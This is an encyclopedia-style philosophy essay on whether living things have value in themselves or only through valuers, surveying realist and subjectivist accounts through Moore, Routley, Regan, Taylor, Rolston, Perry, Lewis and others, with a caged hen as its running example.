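# Does life have value in itself, or only the value that valuers give it?

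## What it means to say that life has value in itself

Whether living things matter in their own right, or only because someone cares about them, is a question in metaethics, which studies what value judgements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists hold that some lives have value whether or not anyone values them. Subjectivists and several related schools hold that all value comes from valuers, meaning beings with attitudes for or against things. Some of them count only humans as valuers, some only rational beings, and some every creature that can feel.

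Until about a century ago, most moral philosophers gave the realist answer that a thing's goodness is a genuine property of it, as real as its being pleasant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised by Michael Zimmerman and Ben Bradley in June 2025). Thomas Hobbes and David Hume disagreed. Hobbes held that the goodness of a thing consists in someone's desire for it, and Hume that people project their own sentiments onto whatever they call good. Doubt spread after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness would have to be a "nonnatural" property, unlike the ordinary features that make a thing good. Environmental ethics, which began as a field in the early 1970s, applied the question to nature. *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?* (Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, 2019) cites Andrew Light's judgement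 that the field's main question ever since has been how nature could count morally in itself, and not only because people need or enjoy it.

For example, a caged hen has a broken bone and is in pain. No human knows about the pain or minds it. Is the pain still bad, and if so, what makes it bad?

People who debate whether life has value in itself often talk past each other, because philosophers use "intrinsic value" in at least three senses. It can mean the value a thing has for its own sake, the value that depends only on the thing's own nature, or value that exists independently of anyone's valuing. In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) separated these senses and remarked that anyone looking for fallacies of equivocation would find "rich pickings" in environmental ethics.

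### Final value and intrinsic value

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. A farmer who keeps a hen for its eggs values it instead as a means to something else. Zimmerman and Bradley illustrate final value by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why each thing is good, we eventually reach something about which we can only say "It just is", and that thing has final value. A vet who set the hen's broken bone could ask why doing so was good, and would probably stop at the hen's relief.

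Moore used "intrinsic value" more narrowly. He called a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". A thing's intrinsic nature is, roughly, what is true of it without reference to anything else. A ball's intrinsic nature includes its being round but not its being loved by a child. Moore's test was to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would still be good.

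Final value and intrinsic value may not be the same thing. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin show why with the example of an original Van Gogh and a perfect replica by an anonymous art student. The two canvases share every intrinsic property, yet someone can coherently value the original more for its own sake, without considering its price. The only difference that could justify this is that Van Gogh painted the original, which is a fact about the canvas's relation to him. So part of the original's final value rests on a relation and cannot be intrinsic value in Moore's sense.

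Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher at Harvard, argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) that final value, which a thing has for its own sake, should be kept apart from intrinsic value, which it owes to its own nature alone. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend the same conclusion in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), and add that almost nobody has questioned that whatever has intrinsic value also has final value. One reply, which Zimmerman and Bradley trace to the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, is that if anything here is good for its own sake, it is the fact that the pan plays this part in people's lives. On this view, the pan itself is good only through its connection with that fact. The fact may then owe its value to its own nature alone, in which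 case the two kinds of value would coincide.

Among living things, the distinction matters most for those that people value for being rare or wild. O'Neill points out that rarity is a relation, since a species is rare only because few others like it exist. But someone can care about a rare orchid both for its own sake and because it is rare, so it doesn't follow that rare species matter only as means. Likewise, someone can deny that the hen has intrinsic value in Moore's sense without denying that it matters for its own sake.

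### Independence from valuers

Whether value depends on a valuer is a further question. The philosopher Ronald Sandler distinguishes subjective from objective intrinsic value, and McFarland (2026), in *Intrinsic Value*, applies the distinction to wild animals and places. Subjective intrinsic value is "created by human valuing". Mementos, rituals and historical sites have it because people value them for what they are, not for what they bring about. Objective intrinsic value is "not humanly conferred" and exists regardless of anyone's attitudes. Sandler's example is the value of persons. According to McFarland, the practical difference lies in who is wronged. A vandal who defaces a treasured monument wrongs the people who treasure it, whereas someone who injures a person wrongs that person.

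Both kinds are forms of final value, so saying that something is valuable "for its own sake" doesn't specify which kind it has. If the hen has only the first kind, its value is conferred, meaning that it has value because some valuer values it or would value it under stated conditions. If it has the second, its value is inherent, and it would keep that value even if nobody cared about it. Sandler's wording mentions only human valuing, which leaves out the possibility, important later, that the hen is itself a valuer. Terminology varies a good deal between authors. O'Neill notes that J. Baird Callicott used "inherent value" for what this report calls final value and "intrinsic value" for the objective kind, while Paul Taylor used the two terms the other way round.

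A truth is called stance-independent if nobody's attitudes, beliefs or agreements, actual or hypothetical, make it true. *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but its value of $1,000 depends on what people think, because it would be worth less if everyone thought it was worth less. Realists think the badness of the hen's pain is independent of attitudes, like the diamond's composition, while subjectivists think it depends on them, like the diamond's price.

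A misleading argument against realism about the badness of pain starts from the fact that pain exists only in minds. Without minds, there would be no pain, and so no badness of pain. On this argument, the badness of pain therefore depends on minds, so realism about it must be false.

The word "depends" is ambiguous. The hen's pain depends on the hen's mind in order to exist, but it does not follow that its badness depends on anyone's approval or disapproval. A realist can say that the pain is bad because of how it feels, and that it would feel that way whatever anyone thought of it. Ross also combined objective value with dependence on minds. O'Neill counts him among the objectivists about value, yet Ross wrote that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. Classical utilitarians identify goodness with happiness, which is a mental state, and can still hold that this is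 so regardless of anyone's opinion. Joyce observes that if every sort of dependence on minds counted against realism, realists would have hardly any serious moral theories left to hold.

Elizabeth Tropman has proposed a more exact test, which Joyce reports. The fact that something is good or bad is objective if it does not depend only on what some actual or hypothetical agent thinks or feels about its being good or bad, or on how such an agent feels about the thing itself. By this test, the badness of the hen's pain is objective if the pain is bad because of its felt quality. If the pain is bad only because the hen dislikes it, and a hen counts as an agent, then its badness is not objective, even though no human attitude is involved. The distinction between needing a mind and needing an attitude therefore removes the quick argument against realism, but it leaves the harder question of whether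 a creature's own dislike of its pain is what makes the pain bad.

Some writers ignore this difference and use "subjectivism" more loosely. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard applies it to any theory that identifies good ends by reference to a psychological state, including hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake. By that definition, anyone who thinks the hen's pain is bad simply because it hurts is a subjectivist, though in the more common usage that person may be a realist.

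An account of value can also refer to attitudes without requiring anyone to hold them. Three accounts, adapted from Joyce, tie the badness of the hen's pain to a woman called Mary. On the first, the pain is bad if Mary disapproves of it; on the second, if she would disapprove of it if she knew about it; on the third, if it merits her disapproval. The first two make the badness depend on Mary's actual or possible attitude. On the third, she could be wrong to be indifferent. Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing, among others, analysed goodness in this third way, holding that a thing is good for its own sake if it is fitting to value it for its own sake.

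Zimmerman and Bradley set out a difficulty that Krister Bykvist raised for the analysis of value in terms of fitting attitudes. Suppose there are happy egrets and nobody to welcome their happiness. If happiness is good, this whole state of affairs is presumably good too. But nobody can welcome it, because if a welcomer existed, this state of affairs would not obtain. The same difficulty arises for badness when an animal, such as a hen, is in pain and nobody anywhere deplores it. Defenders of the analysis can restrict it to attitudes that do not require the state of affairs to obtain, or to be believed to obtain. But they must then leave out such natural responses to a good as promoting it or taking pleasure in it.

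Calling the pain bad is ambiguous in one more way. The pain is bad for the hen, and it may also be bad without qualification. Zimmerman and Bradley illustrate the difference with a healthy villain, whose health is good for him even though someone might think it bad that such a man thrives. Korsgaard, however, argues in *The Natural History of the Good* (2025) that everything good must be good for someone.

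### What counts as a life

"Life" needs to be defined as carefully as "value". A rosebush is alive in the biological sense because it grows, reproduces and dies. The hen is alive in that sense and is also sentient, meaning that it can feel pleasure and pain. A creature may also have a life that can go well or badly for it, which is not quite the same as being sentient. If the farmer kept the hen too heavily drugged to feel anything, many people would still say that its life was going badly for it.

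Philosophers dispute how far this last sense extends. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that a being has a good of its own if it can thrive, flourish, or be well or ill, and that such beings are broadly those that have a life, which includes the rosebush. O'Neill applies the idea to greenfly, the small insects that infest roses. Mild winters are good for greenfly, whatever the gardener wants. On O'Neill's account, a living thing flourishes when it develops the characteristics normal for its species in conditions normal for that species, and one can describe those conditions without mentioning human observers. He goes further than von Wright and allows that an ant colony or a workers' cooperative has a good of its own, though neither has a life except metaphorically.

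Living things have goods that no one conferred on them, but O'Neill himself denies that this is enough to give them inherent value, the kind that doesn't depend on whether anyone cares. The gardener knows what makes greenfly flourish and can consistently think that they ought to come to harm. People can discover what is good for a virus, or for a dictatorship, and conclude only that they should prevent it. A thing's having a good of its own is therefore different from its having moral standing, which is being something whose good others must take into account for its own sake. Inferring the second from the first requires a further premise. An obvious candidate is that sentience gives a thing moral standing, which would admit the hen and exclude the virus.

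What is supposed to have the value also matters. It could be the hen, the hen's being alive, or particular episodes in its life, such as an hour without pain. Someone may therefore hold that the hen's pain is bad while doubting that its bare survival is good. William Frankena began his list of intrinsic goods with "life, consciousness, and activity", and philosophers have read such lists as lists of properties, facts or states of affairs. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, ascribed "absolute value" to rational beings themselves. Zimmerman and Bradley think it best to read Kant as concerned with how people ought to behave towards such beings, not with how much good their existence adds to the world.

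### Five accounts of value judgements

Realists think that a claim such as "the hen's pain is bad" purports to report a fact and is true if it gets that fact right, and that at least some claims of this kind are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats these views as common ground among realists, and mentions that on some accounts realists must also hold that the facts are independent of human thought and practice. This further condition is essential in the dispute over the value of life, because without it most subjectivists would count as realists. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, says that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is right, just as they cannot make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe.

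Subjectivists think value claims can be true, but only because of the attitudes of valuers. In the crudest version, "the hen's pain is bad" means "I disapprove of the hen's pain". Joyce uses the word "subjectivism" only for theories on which people report their own attitudes in this way. More careful versions appeal to the attitudes valuers would have if they were well informed and had thought the matter through.

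Constructivists hold that truths about value are whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who values or reasons. In one version that Schwenkenbecher and Rubin describe, an act is wrong if the person judging it would subscribe to norms against it once she had adjusted all her beliefs and values until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Constructivism is hard to separate from subjectivism. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin classify as constructivist a theory on which a thing is good if the person judging would value it in ideal conditions, but others would call that theory a refined subjectivism.

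Expressivists deny that value judgements describe anything. In the starkest version, A. J. Ayer's from 1936, calling stealing money wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special disapproval. Later expressivists, especially Simon Blackburn, have tried to justify speaking of moral truth, and even of mind-independence, without giving up this denial. Blackburn calls this project quasi-realism.

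Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie, who named the view in 1977, agree with realists that moral talk commits speakers to objective values, but they think there are no such values. Joyce compares the position to atheism, since atheists accept that "God exists" is a claim about how things are but think it is untrue. An error theorist who denies that it is wrong to leave the hen in pain is not calling it permissible, because on this view claims about what is permissible are untrue too.

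| Position | Can value claims be true? | Are some of them true? | Is their truth stance-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constructivism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expressivism | No, in the basic form | Disputed | Disputed |
| Error theory | Yes | No | None is true, though all purport to be true in this way |

The expressivist's row is less settled than the others. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin argue that expressivists can accept both that there are moral facts and that these are stance-independent, provided we understand these claims properly. Whether this works depends largely on what "true" means. On a deflationary view, to call it true that the hen's pain is bad is only to say that the hen's pain is bad, which an expressivist can accept. Critics reply that an expressivist who repeats everything a realist says is no longer a rival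 to realism. But even Ayer's kind of expressivist can use the idea of final value, because disapproving of the hen's pain for its own sake is a different attitude from disapproving of it only because injured hens lay fewer eggs.

Stance-independence is also different from whether one morality applies to everybody. Joyce imagines someone who thinks that different duties bind different castes and that this is simply how the universe is. That person is both a relativist and a realist. Conversely, a philosopher may hold that the responses of one ideally informed and impartial observer determine what is right for everyone. On this view morality is universal but, by Joyce's classification, not objective.

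A place in the table also does not commit anyone to a view about hens. O'Neill thinks many muddles come from confusing the source of value with its object. A subjectivist who thinks all value comes from human attitudes can still value hens, forests or the whole living world for their own sake. A realist can believe that the objective moral facts concern only human beings, so that a hen's pain matters only if it troubles somebody.

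## The realist case for value that nobody conferred

Realism alone does not settle which living things have value. A realist needs a further argument to show that a hen or a forest has value whether or not anyone cares about it. In several of the best-known arguments, philosophers consider a world without human valuers, either an imagined one or the world before humans existed, and ask whether it contains anything of value.

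### Moore's two worlds

Moore devised his example to answer Henry Sidgwick, an older Cambridge philosopher who thought that only happiness was good for its own sake. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in a passage that *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) quotes at length. He asks readers to imagine the most beautiful world they can, with mountains, rivers, trees and stars in exquisite proportion, and then a world that is "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody enjoys the beauty or hates the filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that people would do well to produce it instead of the ugly one if they could.

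If beauty mattered only for what it gives to those who contemplate it, a beautiful world with nobody in it would be no better than an ugly one. But the beautiful world is better, so beauty has some value apart from its effect on anyone. This argument applies Moore's isolation test to a comparison. Because nobody is there to benefit, any difference in value between the two worlds must be a difference in final value.

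One worry is that readers add an observer without meaning to. Moore tells them to fill the good world with whatever they "most admire", and a reader who does so pictures a landscape and enjoys the view. Their preference for the good world may then be a response to the imagined view.

Part of this worry is easy to answer. Every judgement needs someone to make it, but what is judged need not depend on that person. We can judge that the Earth had a moon before anyone saw it, and the moon does not depend on us. We can also picture a valley from a particular spot without supposing that anyone stands there. The remaining doubt is about evidence, because it is hard to know whether we would still prefer the beautiful world after truly setting aside the pleasure of looking at it.

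Lamb traces how Moore himself came to doubt his verdict. Even in *Principia Ethica*, Moore thought the value of unobserved beauty negligible beside the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless it entailed that somebody was having an experience. His change of mind does not refute the example, but it weakens the example's appeal to intuition.

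Even if Moore was right the first time, his example wouldn't show that the value is independent of valuers, because people can have attitudes towards worlds that contain no people. O'Neill makes this point about emotivists, who are expressivists of Ayer's kind. An emotivist can want rainforests to survive after humans are extinct, or even wish that humans had never existed. She can therefore prefer Moore's beautiful world for its own sake while denying that her preference reports any fact. The isolation test can help separate what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means, but it can't show where the value comes from. Besides, the value in Moore's example is beauty, which a lifeless world of rock and sea could also have.

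### The last man

Richard Routley, a philosopher at the Australian National University who later took the name Sylvan, proposed a thought experiment in 1973. The last man survives the collapse of the world system and sets about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant". Routley adds that the man can do it painlessly, as in the best abattoirs.

Routley was attacking a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man complies with this principle, at least if "others" means other people, or if harming an animal means making it suffer. The principle therefore permits what he does. Routley thought that what he does is wrong, and concluded that the principle is false.

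As Lamb points out, the 1973 paper goes no further than this and never mentions intrinsic value. Routley drew a conclusion about value only in 1980, in a paper with Val Routley, later known as Val Plumwood. They also used the example against the principle that things have value only if humans use them, care about them or made them. They now explained that the last man does wrong because he destroys things of value.

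To argue from the wrongness of the last man's act to inherent value, a realist has to show that the act is wrong because something valuable is lost, and that this value was neither usefulness nor something valuers had conferred. Usefulness is easy to rule out because, as Lamb notes, the last man could time the destruction to begin just after his own death, when nobody would be left to use anything.

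It is harder to show that the loss itself is bad, and not just the man's behaviour. Perhaps people object because he kills for the sake of it, which is ugly whatever the victims are worth. Routley anticipated this objection with a second example. Radiation has made a large population sterile, and they know they are the last people. They humanely exterminate every wild animal, eliminate the fish of the seas and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They may believe that this is the way to salvation, or they may just want to keep busy to avoid brooding on their extinction. Routley thought that they too behaved badly, although they bear nature no malice. When J. Baird Callicott retold the story in 1979, he made the last people bitter. As Lamb observes, this spoils the example, since people could again be objecting to the motive and not the loss.

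But people can have vices without being malicious. O'Neill argues that the last man's vandalism shows he is living a worse life than a human being could, because he fails to recognise the goods of other living things. The last people might have the same fault even if they mean well.

This explanation probably still depends on the trees having value. Few people would think the last man vicious for smashing icicles. If burning a forest is worse, something about forests must explain the difference, since nobody can be callous towards a thing that merits no concern. The appeal to vice therefore seems to work only if the forest merits some response. This leaves open whether the forest would merit that response regardless of anyone's attitudes.

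A subjectivist can also accept that something valuable is lost. Lamb quotes Robert Elliot, who argued in 1978 that a thing has value only if someone values it at some time, though not necessarily while it exists. On this view, people alive today who want forests to outlast humanity already give value to the forests that the last man burns. Routley had objected to resting the value of nature on human preferences, writing that the blue whale's survival should not depend on "what humans know or what they see on television". Many people will agree, but the objection is weaker against the preferences people would have if they were well informed. The Routleys rejected both subjectivism and objectivism about value, and called their own position "nonjectivism" rather than realism.

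Some philosophers reject the verdict itself. Don Mannison, an early critic, held that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". He asked what anyone could say to a person who felt there was nothing wrong with the last man's act. Mannison thought a survey might show that most people condemn the act, but not that they are right to.

The example also combines very different kinds of victims. If the last man kills a hen painlessly, it loses whatever pleasures it would have had, so someone who thinks that only pleasure is good can condemn him for that. The hen may also be a valuer, in which case the world he leaves behind still has valuers in it. To test whether life without feeling, such as a tree's, has value, we should suppose that the animals are already gone and that he burns only the forest, though we would probably be less inclined to condemn him then.

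### Regan's subjects-of-a-life

The philosopher Tom Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, argues from beliefs that most people already hold about human beings. Infants and people with severe mental impairments cannot reason about moral principles, but it would be wrong to treat them as resources for everyone else. Their rights must therefore rest on something other than moral reasoning. According to Regan, the only property that these people share with normal adults is being a "subject-of-a-life" (*Animal Ethics (Regan)*, 2010). Many animals have this property too, so consistency requires us to accept that they have the same value as human beings and the same right to respectful treatment.

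A subject-of-a-life has a unified mental life. It perceives, believes, desires, remembers, anticipates and acts on intentions, and it feels pleasure, pain and emotions such as fear and contentment. What happens to it matters to it. An amoeba is not a subject-of-a-life because, as Regan puts it, amoebae are in the world but not aware of it. He admits that nobody knows exactly where to draw the line, so he argues only about what he considers clear cases, mentally normal mammals aged one or more. In later work he found abundant reason to include birds and thought that fish might qualify. The caged hen is therefore probably a subject-of-a-life, while the rosebush is not.

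Regan calls the value of such creatures "inherent value", but he means more by it than value that nobody conferred. It is a status modelled on Kant's idea of persons as ends in themselves, though Kant reserved that status for moral agents. An individual either has it or lacks it, and all who have it have it equally, however happy, talented or useful they are. No total of benefits to others can justify deliberately harming an individual who has it.

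This value belongs to the individual, not to the individual's life. R. G. Frey, a utilitarian critic, objected that the life of a person with senile dementia is less valuable than that of a normal adult. Regan replied that Frey had confused the quality of a life with the value of the individual living it. A hen in constant pain has a bad life, but on Regan's view the hen is worth no less than a contented one. In a response published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Frey denied any confusion and said he knew of nobody in ethical theory who had made sense of Regan's notion.

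Regan postulates inherent value because he thinks the best moral theory needs it; he does not claim to perceive it. He judges theories by their consistency, precision, scope and simplicity, and by how well they fit the moral beliefs people hold after careful and impartial thought. Jan Narveson objected that two contradictory principles could each fit such beliefs. Regan answered that fit is only one of five tests, and conceded that passing all five makes a principle reasonable to accept but does not show that it is true.

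After that concession, his argument gives realism less support than it might seem to. Constructivists who take reflective equilibrium as their standard of truth could accept every step. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the hen has whatever kind of value an infant has. So someone who is sure that an infant would matter even if nobody loved it would have a good reason to think the same of the hen.

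Regan's argument is weakest in its premise that being a subject-of-a-life is the only relevant property these human beings share. They can also feel, and more animals may be sentient than have the mental life Regan describes. Newborns have feelings, but it is less clear that they anticipate or plan anything, and his cautious line at one year does not settle their case. Regan can reply that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for value but not necessary. That protects his conclusion about hens but leaves the value of simpler creatures undecided.

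### Taylor and Rolston on organisms without minds

In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor (1981) argues for what he calls a life-centred ethics, in which every wild organism has inherent worth, whether or not it has a mind. He starts from the fact that living things can fare well or badly. A bulldozer can harm a tree by crushing its roots, and water and fertiliser can help it grow. Both affect the tree's own good, even though Taylor assumes that trees have no feelings, desires or knowledge.

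Taylor calls each organism a teleological centre of life, meaning a unified system of activities directed towards its own preservation and well-being. People can look at the world from its standpoint by working out which events help or harm it, without imagining that it is conscious. Taylor leaves open whether some self-regulating machines also have a good of their own.

To have inherent worth, in Taylor's sense, is to have a good that every moral agent ought to take into account and that is worth promoting for the organism's own sake. Like O'Neill, he accepts that this does not follow from merely having a good. He also denies that inherent worth is a mysterious objective property that scientists could detect. People need reasons to ascribe it, and he looks for those reasons in a general outlook on nature:

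- Humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species.
- The natural world is a web in which living things depend on one another.
- Each organism pursues its own good in its own way.
- Humans are not by nature superior to other living things.

Taylor relies most on denying that humans are superior to other organisms. People who rank humans first usually cite reason, creativity or moral freedom. Taylor replies that these abilities are valuable to humans much as speed is valuable to a cheetah, which would not survive if it ran only as fast as a person. Choosing human abilities as the standard assumes the superiority it is supposed to establish. He compares the belief that every human outranks every other organism with the old belief that nobles outranked commoners by birth.

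The comparison with nobility is not entirely fair, because nobles and commoners did not differ by nature in their abilities, whereas humans and trees do. Lombardi (1983), in *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, accepts that there are reasons to ascribe worth to all living things, but argues that their different capacities justify ascribing different levels of it, which makes it reasonable to reserve rights for human beings. Even if Taylor is right that no species is superior, it does not follow that all organisms have worth, since no species would be superior if none had any worth. And someone who thinks that sentience matters need not claim that humans are superior, only that what happens to a hen matters to it in a way that nothing matters to a tree.

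Taylor's theory also covers less than its talk of all life suggests, because he limits the essay to wild organisms. He does not deny that animals bred and kept by humans have a good of their own. But his ethics of respect for nature deals with them only so far as keeping them affects wild ecosystems, so it would take a separate argument to cover the treatment of a caged hen for the hen's own sake.

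Holmes Rolston III, another founder of environmental ethics, argues that organisms were defending goods of their own long before there were humans to value anything. Plants healed their wounds, resisted infection and set seed, and so maintained themselves as the kind of thing they were. If some of these outcomes were good for them then, humans later discovered that good rather than created it. Taylor compares the 600 million years or more since algae appeared to the length of a football pitch, of which *Homo sapiens* occupies the last fifteen centimetres. In *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, Rolston also objects to presenting everything good in nature as a service to people, which limits justice to "just us".

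Rolston and Taylor disagree about species. Rolston thinks a species is a form of life with a good that its members carry on, so extinction is a greater loss than the deaths of the last individuals. Taylor accepts that a population has a good, but explains it as the average good of its members over the generations. O'Neill gives a reason to doubt that a group's good is always such an average. An ant colony may do best when most of its ants die, and an ecosystem flourishes partly because some of its animals eat others.

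### From having a good to giving others a reason

Rolston's appeal to the past makes a strong case that some things were good for organisms before any human cared. Callicott objects that value requires a conscious valuer, but O'Neill's objection doesn't depend on that claim. He grants that organisms, including the gardener's greenfly, have goods of their own, but denies that this alone gives anyone a reason to promote those goods. We would first need a reason to think that an organism is the sort of thing whose good we ought to promote.

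A general duty to bring about as much objective good as possible might seem to supply these grounds. O'Neill thinks this fails for the same reason as a utilitarianism that gives weight to a sadist's pleasure. In his view, the flourishing of the AIDS virus has no weight at all as an end in itself, so doctors who fight the virus are not overriding a small claim of its own with the patient's larger one. Taylor's principle of moral consideration would give at least some weight to the good of every wild organism, including a parasite, though other goods can override it. Readers who find it absurd to feel even slight regret for a tapeworm killed by a cure have a reason to side with O'Neill.

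O'Neill proposes that caring about many other living things for their own sake is part of a flourishing human life, as friendship is. Someone who helps a friend only in the hope of a return is not much of a friend, and in the same way a person must care about the forest itself to gain the good that comes from caring. He admits that someone would still have to show that the best human life includes such care. If he is right, the forest's good is independent of human beings, but our reason to protect it comes partly from what is good for us, which is less than most defenders of inherent value want.

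Some realists try to cross the gap by appealing to sentience instead. They start with the badness of pain rather than with forests, because the hen's pain seems bad in itself in a way that the greenfly's failure to thrive does not, if greenfly feel nothing.

### Realism without a list

Realists disagree as much as anyone about what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes Moore's realism as close to Sidgwick's, yet they disagreed about whether unseen beauty had any value. In 1912 Moore changed his mind about beauty but remained a realist. As O'Neill says, one can claim that moral statements can be true or false without specifying which of them are true.

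Proving that something has final value does not show that life has it. Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* recounts one such proof, from the Routleys, that begins with tools. Nobody would have invented shovels except for digging, and instruments make sense only if they serve some end. It may follow that something is valuable as an end, but that end could be human comfort. Opponents of inherent value cannot win by definition either. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley criticize philosophers who define "value" or "moral" so that only human concerns could qualify. They argue that ordinary usage imposes no such limit, and that a definition that does so presents a substantive claim as a matter of meaning.

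A realist may hold that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and pain the only thing bad. On that view, a hen's pain is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, but its merely being alive has no value, and the last man who burns a forest with no animals in it destroys nothing that matters. Taylor's biocentrist would condemn him, because she believes each tree's life has value in itself. Yet she and the realist who values only pleasure could agree that value does not depend on valuers.

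## Subjectivism and the question of who does the valuing

Subjectivists deny what Taylor's biocentrist and the realist about pleasure agree on. They hold that nothing has value unless some valuer is for it, and that nothing is bad unless some valuer is against it. Most versions of the view fit one schema:

> x has final value if and only if valuer A, under conditions C, values x for its own sake.

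Badness works in the same way. The caged hen's pain is bad if A, under C, is against it for its own sake.

Subjectivism appeals partly because it is simple. McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, reports that critics of realists such as Rolston commonly complain that it is easy to believe water existed before there were conscious beings, but much harder to believe that value did. If valuers create value, nobody has to explain how it could exist without them.

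A realist can accept the schema without becoming a subjectivist. She may think that a perfectly wise judge would value all and only good things, because recognising them is part of being wise. The schema would then hold for that judge. But she would say that the judge values things because they are good, whereas a subjectivist says that things are good because A values them.

### Choosing the valuer

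If A is the speaker, "the hen's pain is bad" is true when a sympathetic vet says it and false when an indifferent farmer does. The vet need not tolerate the farmer's indifference, although critics sometimes object that subjectivism requires it. In *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, the blogger travistalks imagines meeting someone who approves of setting the blogger on fire. A subjectivist can agree that this person approves of it and still call it wrong and intervene, because a subjectivist's moral claims are about the subjectivist's own attitudes. Disagreement is a harder problem for subjectivism, because if the vet and the farmer each report their own attitudes, both speak truly and neither contradicts the other, yet they seem to disagree about the hen.

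If the valuer is a whole society, its members can disagree about what their society is against. But on this view, if nobody in a society minded keeping hens in cages, the first reformer to call the hens' pain bad would have said something false. Jocelyn Maclure defends a constructivist view on which both shared history and evolution help explain how morality developed. On a view of this kind, the reformer could appeal to something her society already values, such as sparing animals needless pain, and argue that cages are inconsistent with it. But if her society's indifference to the hens' pain were consistent with everything else it values, she would have nothing to appeal to.

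If A is humanity as a whole, people may never agree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence, which is how to treat cases where only some of us respond in the way that is supposed to make something a value. If value requires unanimity, a few sadists could prevent the hen's pain from being bad. If a majority is enough, subjectivists need to explain why its attitudes create value when a minority's do not.

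So far the hen's own attitude has not counted. If A can be the creature itself, the hen's pain is bad because the hen is against it, whatever any human thinks. Rolston remarked that lemurs value their own lives even though they cannot reflect on what they value, and *Intrinsic Value in Nature* accepts that many conscious animals may value themselves. Rolston went further and held that trees value themselves too, because natural selection has equipped them to defend their lives.

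Callicott (2002), in *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics*, concludes that Rolston is less of an objectivist than he seems. If a tree has value because it values itself, its value still depends on a valuer. But a tree has no attitudes, so "values" can't mean the same for a tree as for a lemur. If Rolston drops the word, he is left with the claim that a tree has a good of its own, which faces O'Neill's objection.

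### Actual attitudes or informed ones

Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, worked out the simplest choice of C in *General Theory of Value* (1926). On his theory, anything acquires value when anyone takes an interest in it, where an interest is any attitude for or against something, such as wanting, liking or fearing. He wrote that the silence of a desert has no value until a traveller finds it lonely and terrifying. A is therefore any creature with interests, which clearly includes the hen, and C adds nothing to the attitudes the creature actually has.

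On Perry's view, a sadist who enjoys watching the hen suffer also gives value to what he enjoys. Perry accepted that one thing can be good in relation to one interest and bad in relation to another. He compared values partly by the strength of the interests and partly by how many interests they include. This probably counts against a lone sadist, but the result is less clear when a large crowd enjoys the spectacle. Actual attitudes can also rest on ignorance. If the hen wants to drink from a poisoned trough, its interest gives the water value on this view.

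David Lewis tried to avoid such results in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). He argued that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it when we imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. To value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes not to crave it does not value it. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, but people can still be wrong about value. A farmer who has never thought about what the cage is like for the hen may be indifferent to its pain, although he would care if he imagined that pain properly.

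Lewis's definition of valuing has an awkward consequence for animals. The hen wants its pain to stop, but it probably has no desires about its own desires, so it is not a valuer in his sense. Its pain can be bad only if "we" would be disposed to be against it. Perry's theory counts the hen as a valuer, but it also counts sadists and people who value things by mistake. Lewis's definition filters out many such mistakes.

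A stricter choice of C makes A an idealised reasoner. Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, proposed that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by the principles of reason. One candidate for such a principle is limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable. If this principle is valid, a person who knows she can relieve someone's pain but sees nothing desirable in doing so is irrational. Lewis thought that reclassifying caring about the right things as "rationality" did not help. Smith disagreed, but he conceded that if no such principles are valid, judgements of rightness are strictly speaking false. In that case, he would consider revising the concept and accepting a relativist version of the theory.

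Smith's proposal makes subjectivism harder to distinguish from realism. If the principle of limited altruism is valid regardless of what anyone wants, the principle itself seems to explain why relieving pain is right, and the ideal reasoner only follows it. Making C more demanding reduces what valuers' attitudes contribute, but making it less demanding lets people's ignorance and cruelty play a larger part in determining what has value.

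### The source of value and its location

O'Neill warns against confusing the source of value with its object, and Callicott similarly distinguishes the source of value from its location. Humans may be the source of a fish's value, but that value is located in the fish, not in any benefit to humans.

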